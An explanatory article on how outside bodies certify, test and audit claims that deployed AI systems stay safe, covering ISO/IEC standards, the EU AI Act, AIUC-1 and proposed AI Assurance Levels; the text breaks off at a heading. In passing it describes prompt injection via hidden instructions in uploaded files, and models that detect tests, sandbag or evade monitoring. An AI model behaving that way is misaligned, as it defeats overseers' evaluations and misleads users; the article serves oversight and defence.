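# Third-party attestation of AI behavioral stability claims

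## What is claimed, who attests it, and who vouches for the attesters

In third-party attestation, an outside body reviews evidence about a product, process or organization and formally states that it meets specified requirements. Buyers and governments have long relied on such statements for medical devices, laboratory results and company accounts. AI developers now make claims that seem to call for the same treatment. They say that a deployed chatbot, or an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools as well as answering questions), resists attempts to trick it and will keep behaving safely after release. Whether any outsider can attest to such a claim is an open question, as is how much to believe the claim when no outsider has attested to it.

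### The claim and its four parts

A behavioral stability claim is a statement that a named deployed AI system will keep its tested safety behavior under manipulation, in ordinary use and after changes. It bundles together four separate assertions:

- The system resists deliberate manipulation. People who work at making it misbehave fail.
- It holds up in long or unusual use, where nobody is attacking it but the conversation runs to hundreds of messages or goes somewhere the developer never tried.
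- It behaves the same when nobody is testing it. A model that can tell a test from real work could pass the test and act differently afterwards.
- It keeps these properties after updates or reconfiguration, such as a new model version, rewritten instructions or an extra tool.

A developer can have good evidence for one of these and none for another. Suppose, for example, that a software company sells an online shop a customer-service agent that runs on a large language model, looks up orders and addresses, and answers customers by chat. The company states that the agent will not reveal other customers' data, and that this will stay true through the coming year.

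The example is invented, but it could go wrong in ordinary ways. A fraudster claims to be the account holder's husband, or uploads a receipt with hidden instructions to the agent. An honest customer, three hours into a muddled complaint, asks about a parcel that a neighbor ordered. The agent guards the company's test accounts, whose names look made up, more carefully than real ones. In March, the company replaces the underlying model with a cheaper one.

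The claim's wording also poses a difficulty, because it concerns a year that has not happened yet. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the testing, inspection, auditing and certification that show whether something meets specified requirements. It defines verification as confirming that a claim about past events or results is truthful, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Under these definitions, an outsider could verify that the agent leaked nothing in last month's tests, but could confirm only that the promise about the coming year is plausible.

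### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC 17000 sorts assessments by who carries them out. An assessment is a first-party activity when the software company tests its own agent or hires a consultant to test it under the company's control. A second party has a user interest in the agent. The shop is a second party, and so is a consumer group acting for the shop's customers. The standard also counts regulators as second parties when they apply consumer protection laws. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the agent.

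A first party's statement is called a declaration and a third party's is called a certification, while a second party's has no name of its own. None of these statements is by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, so a customer whose address leaked could not sue on the basis of the certificate alone.

A verifier is any outside body that checks a claim and attests to it, whether it calls itself an auditor, a certifier, an evaluator or a notified body (one that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments under EU product law). ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organization's control or authority. The definition has no condition about who pays, so a certifier that the software company picked and pays still counts as a third party.

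*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the US civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, treats independence as a matter of degree. The degree depends on whether the developer controls which systems the assessor may include, what questions the assessor may ask and how much of the findings become public. A hired certifier with a fixed checklist could fully meet the ISO/IEC definition and still be in the middle of this scale. The report also observes that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, which is a good reason to ask what a verifier did before giving weight to the label.

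### From requirement to recognition abroad

A certificate stands at the end of a series of steps taken by different people, and each step depends on the ones before it.

Before a laboratory can test a claim, somebody has to write it as a precise requirement. "Will not reveal other customers' data" is too vague, because it leaves open whether confirming that a certain person has an account counts as revealing data, which attacks the agent must survive, and whether one leak in a million conversations is a failure. Testing against a written requirement assumes that it captures what the shop's customers care about. Bogen advises evaluators to set the acceptable range of results before they run the test, since a threshold chosen afterwards can be fitted to the score.

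Much of this writing has not yet been done for AI systems. The June 2024 draft of ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a planned guide for anyone setting up an AI certification scheme, listed 25 properties that a scheme might cover, including robustness, predictability and privacy. The table meant to give each property's description, common controls, assessment methods and reference standards was blank. The draft noted that nobody can assess conformity to a property that cannot be stated as a specified requirement. ISO/IEC replaced it in August 2026 with a draft international standard, with public comment open until 3 November.

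Testing comes next and supplies facts. It assumes that the test conditions resemble real use and that the system tested in the laboratory is the one the shop runs. The second assumption is hard to satisfy because the object under test might be the language model alone, or the model with its instructions, its filters and its connection to the order database. ISO/IEC's *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment*, which was still a proposal for a further standard in July 2026, reports that assessors have no common way to describe such an object, so descriptions differ in structure, terminology and level of detail. Two laboratories could therefore both report on "the agent" and mean different things.

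A reviewer then considers whether the tests were suitable and sufficient, and someone decides whether they demonstrate that the agent meets the requirement. This adds judgment and assumes that the reviewer has the relevant facts. Buck, a writer at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that producing facts and analyzing evidence are different jobs that probably need different skills, and that much of the writing on AI auditing conflates them. Buck classes the UK AI Security Institute's dangerous-capability tests as producing facts, and the evaluator METR's review of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic as analyzing evidence. Buck also suspects that, once the risks are serious, outsiders should generate only a small part of the relevant facts and the company should report the rest. If so, the typical reviewer will be judging evidence that the client supplied.

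The certificate lets people use the decision without seeing the evidence. Buck describes this as turning private evidence into public conclusions, and notes that it spares the developer from disclosing commercial secrets. But because readers cannot check the reasoning, they cannot tell a sound certificate from a false pass, meaning a certificate for a system that lacks the certified property. They can, however, check the certificate's scope. The 2024 ISO/IEC draft suggested that a certificate identify the exact AI system, the requirements and their dates, the intended and excluded uses, an expiry date and the verifier's accreditation status.

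After issuing a certificate, the certifier carries out surveillance audits to check whether it is still true. Schellman's *ISO Certification Services Processes*, a US certifier's account of its own practice, schedules the first surveillance audit to begin no later than twelve months after the certification decision and the second during the following year. Clients must disclose significant changes in between. On that timetable, the software company's one-year promise could almost expire before anyone checked it again, unless the company itself reported the change of model in March.

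In accreditation, an authoritative body examines a verifier and attests that it is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. This gives the shop a reason to trust a certifier it has never heard of, provided the accreditation body can tell good assessments from bad ones in a field where the methods are new. The standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what a certifier of AI management systems must be able to do. In India, the accreditation board for certifiers, NABCB, begins with a document review, using a form titled *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The applicant lists its own documents and fills in a column of the checklist, two assessors complete the rest, and the form has room for two rounds of responses. Because this review covers paperwork about how the certifier intends to work, it cannot show whether the certifier would catch a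 leaking agent.

A verifier can also establish its credentials without accreditation. The 2024 ISO/IEC draft listed seven assessment activities, including testing and product certification, and allowed the verifier to declare its own competence for all seven. For six of them, it also allowed accreditation or membership of a group whose members assess one another. In the EU, accreditation has become the normal route for notified bodies. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)679* (2022) counted 2,507 notifications, the formal acts by which member states designate these bodies. Of these, 2,087 (83.2 percent) were based on accreditation, up from 48.4 percent in 2009.

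The last step is mutual recognition, in which one country or accreditation body accepts assessments made under another's system. Accreditation bodies have an international arrangement for this. Mutual recognition saves the software company from paying for a new assessment in every market, but it assumes that verifiers who follow the same written rules in two countries are equally strict.

CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two European standards organizations, arranges the rules for conformity assessment in five levels. Level 1 sets requirements for accreditation bodies, and levels 2 to 4 set them for the verifiers and their procedures. Only level 5 concerns what is being assessed, here the agent. Four of the five levels therefore govern the checkers, and following them does not correct a flawed requirement. If the requirement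 doesn't cover instructions hidden in uploaded receipts, every later step can be done correctly and the agent will still hand over the data.

### Four kinds of attestation

Under the word "certified", or "audited", a buyer may find any of four quite different things.

A management-system certificate concerns the organization. The certifier checks whether the company has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a process for correcting mistakes, for instance under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Some experts who commented on the 2024 ISO/IEC draft did not want AI schemes to rely on such certificates, because an organization sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and both may fall short of what outsiders would accept. Others thought certifying the management system and the AI system together was the strongest arrangement.

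A product certificate concerns the AI system itself. According to the proposal that ISO/IEC circulated with the draft in June 2024, certification of organizations was well under way, but there was a gap in international guidance on how to certify AI systems as products. The missing guidance included a rule for updates. In a note under that heading, the drafters wrote that they were not sure how to determine how large a patch the developer could install before the system needed a fresh assessment.

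The two kinds of certificate are harder to separate for software than for kettles. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so notified bodies under the EU's former medical-device directives expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment. The current regulations do not require this, but CEN and CENELEC knew of no maker of software devices that had chosen a different route. A product certificate for an AI agent would probably also depend largely on how the company works.

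A test report is narrower and records what happened when a laboratory applied a procedure. It may add an interpretation, but it need not conclude that the system is acceptable. Its value depends on how widely the testers searched. Bogen distinguishes open exploration, which can reveal harms nobody foresaw, from measurement against a defined benchmark, which is better at forcing a specific decision. The shop can learn little about other attacks from a clean result on a list of known ones.

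The audit opinion comes from accounting, where an auditor examines a company's statement and gives an opinion on it with one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is the stronger level but not a guarantee, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong opinion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only that nothing has come to light to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

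The table below shows the four kinds applied to the customer-service agent, with invented figures. The audit opinion has two rows because its two strengths support different statements.

| Kind of attestation | What the issuer could truthfully state | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | The company has procedures for assessing privacy risks, testing releases and handling incidents, and was following them when the auditors visited. | Whether the agent leaks data |
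| Product certificate | Version 4.2 of the agent, for use in retail support, met the scheme's written data-protection requirements on the date of issue. | Attacks that the requirements left out, and any version after 4.2 that the scheme does not cover |
| Test report | In 5,000 simulated conversations using a stated set of attacks, the agent revealed another customer's record twice. | Whether two leaks are acceptable, and how the agent does in conversations unlike those 5,000 |
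| Audit opinion, reasonable assurance | In the auditor's opinion, the company's account of last year's data leaks and safeguards is correct in all material respects. | The coming year, and whether a leak too small to be "material" matters to the person whose address it was |
| Audit opinion, limited assurance | Nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that this account is materially wrong. | What a fuller examination would have found |

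The company's original sentence does not appear in the middle column. A product certificate with frequent surveillance would come closest, since it covers the agent itself and someone would check the agent again. An opinion on last year's real conversations would be the best evidence of how the agent behaves outside a test, but only if the company's records include leaks that nobody complained about. Manipulation is easiest to study in a test report, where the reader can at least see which attacks the laboratory tried.

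People take three positions on these limits. The first is that the accredited certification used for other products can be extended to behavioral stability claims. The second is that attesting to these claims requires a new audit profession with deep access to developers' systems, perhaps one that grades its confidence on a scale of AI Assurance Levels. The third is that people should not rely on private certificates for such claims. The disagreement is over six questions: whether testing can show that a model resists manipulation, whether a certificate still describes the running system, whether being paid by the client biases the verdict, whether accreditation keeps verifiers honest, whether a certificate issued in one country should be trusted in another, and how much to discount an uncertified claim.

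## The case for accredited certification

The case for extending accredited certification to AI behavior starts with the institutions that already exist. When a government or an industry wants outsiders to check lifts, medical devices or data security, it writes the requirements. Existing certifiers and laboratories compete for the work, and accreditation bodies examine the certifiers. On this view, AI lacks good requirements and test methods for behavior, but existing institutions could supply nearly everything else.

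### What the existing system offers

Accredited certification has detailed rules on competence and impartiality. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) lists four international standards that matter for AI: ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies, 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems, 17025 for testing laboratories and 17065 for certifiers of products. A firm that tests AI agents by attacking them could seek accreditation as a laboratory, and a firm that certifies agents could seek it as a product certifier. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, so a certifier cannot look for a more lenient one at home.

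The system can also grow without one central body doing all the work, because an accreditation body examines certifiers and each certifier examines many clients. AI certification is already spreading this way. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a page from the British certifier BSI, lists accreditations from American, Dutch and British bodies for certifying AI management systems. The US accounting firm Aprio gained accreditation for the same work in July 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). The supply of certifiers evidently responds to demand, but these accreditations are not evidence that either firm would catch a leaking agent.

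Buyers and regulators also know what to do with the result. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) reports that large companies increasingly include AI governance requirements when they evaluate suppliers, and a purchasing department used to security certificates needs little training to ask for one more. EU law goes further and presumes that a verifier meets the legal requirements for a notified body as far as it meets harmonized standards that cover them. (A harmonized standard is a European standard that gives whoever follows it a legal presumption of compliance.)

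The argument is strongest where developers have promised outside checks but nobody has defined who may do them. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. It calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators judge whether those controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigor. One might hire a firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favorable report.

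Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' quality. Accreditation, "where appropriate", would be a further check on competence and impartiality.

Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if the companies behind the accord had to hire accredited firms. Anyone can check the complaint about missing definitions against the accord's text, but the remedy is harder to judge because Desai offers no evidence that accredited assessors find more faults than others. Desai also grants that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically fit to assess every aspect of an AI system.

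### Certifying the organization

Accredited certification of AI is most developed for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certifier, describes a two-stage audit. In the first stage, the auditor reviews documents such as assigned responsibilities, risk treatment plans and internal audit records. Another reviewer at LRQA must accept the report on this stage before the second can begin. The auditor then checks whether the company follows its own policies and has completed at least one internal audit and one management review.

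In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, the matching standard for certifiers (ISO, 2025). It supplements the general standard for certifiers of management systems with requirements on conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, and suspending or withdrawing a certificate. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new. The standard also has a binding annex on audit time, which matters because a certifier competing on price would otherwise be tempted to spend fewer days with the client.

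For the customer-service agent in the earlier example, such an audit is most useful when the company changes something. If the company replaces the underlying model, a certified management system should include a procedure for testing the replacement before release, and an auditor can check whether staff followed it. The auditor does not have to find out whether the new model performs well. MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, criticizes ISO/IEC 42001 on this point because it sets procedural and governance requirements but not the measurements needed to show that a particular model performs within acceptable limits.

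### Who needs a notified body under EU law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes conformity assessment a legal condition for selling AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list of sensitive ones, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside check under certain EU product laws. The shop's agent is in neither group, so its maker doesn't need a conformity assessment.

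The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out each assessment.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
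|---|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonized standards or official specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system without such standards, or whose provider has not fully applied them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| System for another listed use, such as education or employment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
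| Product, or safety component of a product, under EU laws on medical devices, toys, lifts and similar goods | Usually a notified body; the manufacturer, where the product's own law allows it and harmonized standards or official specifications cover the AI requirements too | 2 August 2028 |

The rules do not apply to systems on the market before these dates unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

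Most of the listed uses therefore never undergo outside verification. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses its own quality management system and technical documentation. It must repeat the assessment only if someone substantially modifies the system. Under the Act's full procedure, by contrast, a notified body assesses the quality management system, examines the technical documentation, can test the AI system, and returns later for surveillance that may include further tests.

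These assessments cover manipulation, because the AI Act's requirements include robustness and cybersecurity. Under the 2026 regulation, a provider that fulfills the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### How a verifier becomes a notified body

Articles 28 to 31 of the AI Act govern how notified bodies are designated. An applicant applies to its country's notifying authority and states which types of AI system it wants to assess. The authority checks whether the applicant is independent of the providers it would assess and has the necessary technical competence. If the applicant passes, the authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states.

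The 2026 regulation added a list of codes that defines the scope of each designation. One set of codes refers to product laws, another to kinds of biometric system, and a third to the underlying technology. Generative AI has its own code, while agentic AI comes under a code for emerging technologies. A body designated for image recognition in medical scanners therefore cannot automatically assess chatbots. The list now covers agents like the shop's, although the law does not require anyone to assess them.

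The AI Act makes it easier for bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to start assessing AI. Where the product law provides for it, they can submit a single application under both laws and have one combined examination. They may also assess AI in those products before they have an AI designation, if their existing notification already covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, the interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends about six months before the rules for products begin to apply. Manufacturers will need fully designated bodies by the time those rules apply, and late designations could leave them waiting.

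The European Union also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for some required third-party assessments. The change covers systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company or corporate group developed both, with exceptions that include AI in regulated products. It also covers AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must pass the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can withdraw the task from a body that does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

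### What the accreditation experts criticize

Jacobs and three colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body mapped the assessment procedures available for each type of high-risk system. Their main objection is that the AI Act borrows its risk classes from older product laws. If a product did not need an outside check before, the Act still does not require one when an AI safety component is added, even though the AI may make it more dangerous.

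A custom-made medical program might inform treatment decisions in which a mistake could kill the patient. The EU's medical-device rules put such software in their highest risk class but exempt it from third-party assessment because it is custom-made and not an implant. Because of that exemption, the AI Act does not count it as high-risk, so the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems do not apply either. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this, and they call for an urgent correction.

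They also doubt that procedures designed for physical products suit AI. In one common combination of procedures, a notified body examines a sample of the product and the manufacturer then controls its own production, with no compulsory audit and no surveillance of its quality management system. That may be enough for a product that stays the same. But a single examination shows little about software that keeps learning or whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The verifier needs to know how the company deals with unexpected behavior and to check the system again while people are using it.

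The Commission's draft of the 2026 regulation would have added an audit of the quality management system for products but dropped the checks on the AI system's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that notified bodies could then, in some cases, approve the organization without assessing the system itself. The text since adopted requires the audit, the documentation checks and surveillance, which addresses much of their criticism.

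Their objections to the borrowed risk classes and to self-assessment without surveillance for most listed uses still stand. Machinery no longer follows the AI Act's assessment route. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The same article is nevertheless fairly good evidence for extending the existing system. It finds that the standards for verifiers are generally well suited to AI, and attributes the faults to the procedures that the law assigns to verifiers. Staff of an accreditation body might be expected to favor accreditation standards, and cases such as the French breast implant scandal, in which a notified body had approved the manufacturer's quality system, count against a favorable reading of the rules. But the four authors identify specific faults in the law, and legislators have already fixed one of them.

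### AIUC-1 step by step

None of these routes would give the online shop a test of its agent. AIUC-1, a private certification standard for AI agents, would. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025, writes the standard and updates it quarterly. Its more than 50 controls cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, by Schellman's account, and goes like this:

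1. The company chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company also has discretion over which tools, data flows and settings are in scope.
2. AIUC compares the company's policies, documentation and technical safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
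3. AIUC helps the company to close them.
4. AIUC attacks the agent. It tries hidden instructions and other tricks, and looks for leaked data, invented answers, harmful outputs and unsafe use of tools. Sensiba, a US accounting firm that audits under the scheme, says that an agent has to face thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate.
5. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent and its controls conform to the standard. Sensiba says this includes the production code, configuration and logs.
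6. AIUC issues a certificate. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company that sells customer-service agents, gives its validity as 12 months, with technical testing at least every three months to keep it.

AIUC's tests come much closer to checking the software company's promise than a management-system audit does. The testers try attacks such as a fraudster's receipt with hidden instructions. If the company swaps the model in March, the next round of tests should come by June, whereas the first surveillance audit of a management system can be a year away. Customers could still talk to a model that AIUC has not tested for up to three months.

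Buyers have to ask for details to judge how far the certificate applies to a particular agent. Zeltser advises them to find out which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Documents alone can be enough to pass some controls on safety and effects on society, and a good result doesn't show that an agent would resist attacks that nobody tried.

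Companies are adopting the scheme anyway. BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, announced its certificate in November 2026 (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* (2026) shows another certificate in a public register. In October the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, announced a joint offering with AIUC that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established type of report on a service company's controls. Desai calls the combination promising. Schellman was the first firm authorized to audit under AIUC-1.

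In this scheme, however, "accredited" means accredited by AIUC itself, and no national accreditation body vouches for the auditors' work on AIUC-1. BSI's three accreditations, for instance, are for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies, which gives it a financial interest in the result.

### The AILuminate program

MLCommons instead measures the AI with standard tests. In February 2026 it announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons plans to let developers run benchmarks before they release a model, first as practice and then as an official test with verified results. It also plans a risk label that summarizes the results for non-specialist buyers, and a framework for adapting the tests to different languages, regions and industries.

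A shared benchmark would let the shop compare two models on the same scale, which two AIUC-1 certificates with different scopes would not allow. MLCommons intends to keep the benchmarks private so that developers cannot train on the questions. The stated purpose of the practice tests, however, is to guide developers as they tune a model, and a developer could improve the score more than the behavior. A label on a model would also leave out much of what makes the shop's agent risky, including its instructions and its access to the order database.

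### Which parts of the claim each scheme reaches

The schemes reach the four parts of a behavioral stability claim to different degrees.

| Scheme | Manipulation | Long or unusual use | When nobody is testing | After changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's procedures only | The company's procedures only | The company's procedures only | Whether the company follows its own process for changes |
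| Notified body under the AI Act | Yes, under robustness and cybersecurity | Partly, through the provider's monitoring of systems in use | Partly, through the same monitoring | New assessment after a substantial modification, and surveillance in between |
| AIUC-1 | Yes, through adversarial tests | Partly, through tests for invented answers and unsafe tool use | Partly, where the auditor reviews production logs | Tests at least every three months |
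| AILuminate | As far as the benchmark includes attacks | As far as the benchmark includes such use | No | Only if the developer has the new version tested |

The column on behavior outside tests is the weakest because production logs and monitoring after sale depend on the company's own records. Adding more adversarial prompts also would not help with a model that recognizes them.

The table is also awkward for supporters of the existing system, because ISO/IEC 42001 has traditional accreditation but does not test behavior, while AIUC-1 tests behavior but has its own accreditation. A notified body could offer both traditional accreditation and behavioral testing, but only for a narrow range of systems, and providers have no legal duty before December 2027.

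Supporters can plausibly argue that a scheme like AIUC-1 could come under the standard for product certifiers, with an accredited laboratory running the attacks. A national accreditation body would then assess the auditors, and the company that wrote the standard and helped the client prepare would no longer do the testing. ISO already allows audits under ISO/IEC 42006 to form part of a wider product scheme of this kind. The harder task is to write a requirement and a test method precise enough for two laboratories to reach the same verdict on the same agent.

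## The case for a new audit profession with deep access

Two laboratories could agree on every test and still have examined only the product the developer gave them. Some specialists think this is not enough evidence to judge the most capable AI models. A developer may run several versions of a model at once, change the filters around it overnight, or keep its strongest system for its own staff. These specialists therefore think an outsider checking the safety claims has to examine the company too, using non-public records and systems.

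*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Its 48 authors work at universities, policy institutes and organizations that test, certify or insure AI systems, and not all of them endorse every claim. Some of their employers, such as METR and AIUC, could gain work if developers adopted the proposal, much as Schellman could from Desai's.

### What a product test can miss

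Brundage and colleagues warn of abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about what it examined but wrong about the risk from the company as a whole. They describe four ways this happens. The auditor may examine a well-behaved flagship chatbot while a version made for one customer runs with weaker safeguards. Staff may switch on a new tool or relax a filter after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together; for example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may help with it in small steps when working as an agent. And a company with a well-defended public service may guard its model weights (the numbers that determine what the model does) so poorly that a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards.

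A certifier could reply that the certificate covered only the version it named. Brundage and colleagues accept that such a finding is not false, but it misleads anyone who treats it as a judgment on the company.

The other half of their case concerns secrecy. Developers have a commercial interest in judging the facts favorably, and outsiders who don't share that interest lack access to the facts. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details would help attackers or competitors and many need an expert to interpret them. Companies in other industries already show confidential material to financial auditors, security testers and prospective buyers under strict terms, so AI developers would be following an established practice.

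Some evidence suggests that early outside testing helps. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But both are government bodies, so this is weaker evidence that private auditors hired by the developers would help.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a process in which third parties rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". They use "frontier" to mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI system, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as addiction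 to AI. They would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how people in the company make decisions.

If the software company that sells the customer-service agent only builds on someone else's model, such an audit would examine the model's developer instead. Brundage and colleagues argue that improvements at the developer benefit every product that uses the model, and that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Someone would still have to test the shop's agent itself.

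### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much the auditor checks rather than takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell which kind of audit they are looking at. The level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how well the company performs, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

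| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through the developer's interface, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any intentional concealment; capabilities that take skill to bring out |
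| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, safety documents, samples of logs and training data, and staff | Negligence; policies that staff do not follow; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
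| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The costs are loose estimates, which Brundage and colleagues give "with very high uncertainty".

At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that the auditor tested the system for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This level is close to limited assurance in accounting, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call it an audit.

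An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own safety tests, attacks the system at length, and can remove its safeguards to see what the model does without them. Staff interviews help the auditor find out whether people follow the written policy. The auditor also compares statistical signatures of the tested model and the deployed one to confirm that they are the same model.

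The two highest levels address deliberate deception. At AAL-3, several auditors work with the company for years, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports. AAL-4 draws on arms control. Separate teams carry out unannounced inspections and check the hardware for tampering, and governments might use such audits to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardizing methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain and assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Outside evaluators already do some work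 of this general kind. METR, for instance, has reviewed Anthropic's risk report and investigated the behavior of OpenAI's agents.

### Where a stability claim would fall

Suppose a frontier developer claims that its chatbot will not help anyone make a chemical weapon, and that this will stay true for a year. The parts of this claim fall at different levels.

An AAL-1 auditor can test resistance to manipulation by spending a few weeks trying to trick the chatbot. An AAL-2 auditor can do so for months and with better information about the safeguards. AAL-2 is also the first level at which auditors check whether the model behaves differently in tests than elsewhere. They investigate sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) and can use access to the model's internals to do so. No level is specifically for testing long or unusual use, but Brundage and colleagues ask for tests that resemble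 real use, and an AAL-2 auditor can consult records of past incidents.

An AAL-2 auditor can confirm that customers are using the model the auditor tested, but the promise about changes needs AAL-3. The proposal introduces automated detection of behavioral drift only at that level, where a certificate automatically loses its status when something material changes. The claim as a whole therefore needs AAL-3, which may not be feasible before 2027, if then.

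An AAL-3 auditor would keep watching the chatbot and withdraw the certificate if the claim stopped being true. Even this auditor would not predict whether the claim will hold for the coming year. People who rely on the chatbot may find prompt withdrawal more useful than a prediction, provided they hear about it before someone gets the dangerous answer.

More access may not remove every doubt. The levels mainly rank how much an auditor has to trust the company. The doubts that remain at AAL-3 include unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended. An auditor with every document and full access to the weights could be nearly sure that the company was hiding nothing and still not know how the model would respond to an untried attack.

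### Keeping auditors independent

An auditor who needs the developer's permission to see anything has a reason to please it, even if the fee is the same whatever the verdict. Brundage and colleagues point out that such an auditor may feel that future work or continued access depends on favorable findings. They propose several safeguards:

- Payment must not depend on the result, and auditors must disclose their financial relationships.
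- Standard contract terms should stop developers from shopping around for a favorable auditor.
- Firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting, and should not depend on any single client for a material share of their revenue.
- People who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period.
- Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company they audit. Other members of the team should disclose theirs.

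The last rule is a compromise because many experts hold shares in frontier AI companies, and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified people. The revenue rule is also awkward. Other professions often set the threshold at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees, which an auditor of frontier AI could easily exceed because there are so few developers to audit.

Brundage and colleagues would prefer that developers not pay their auditors directly. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they require someone other than the developer to pay. They also want accreditation for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. They therefore disagree with supporters of the existing system more about what an auditor should examine than about whether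 anyone should supervise auditors.

### Illinois makes an annual audit compulsory

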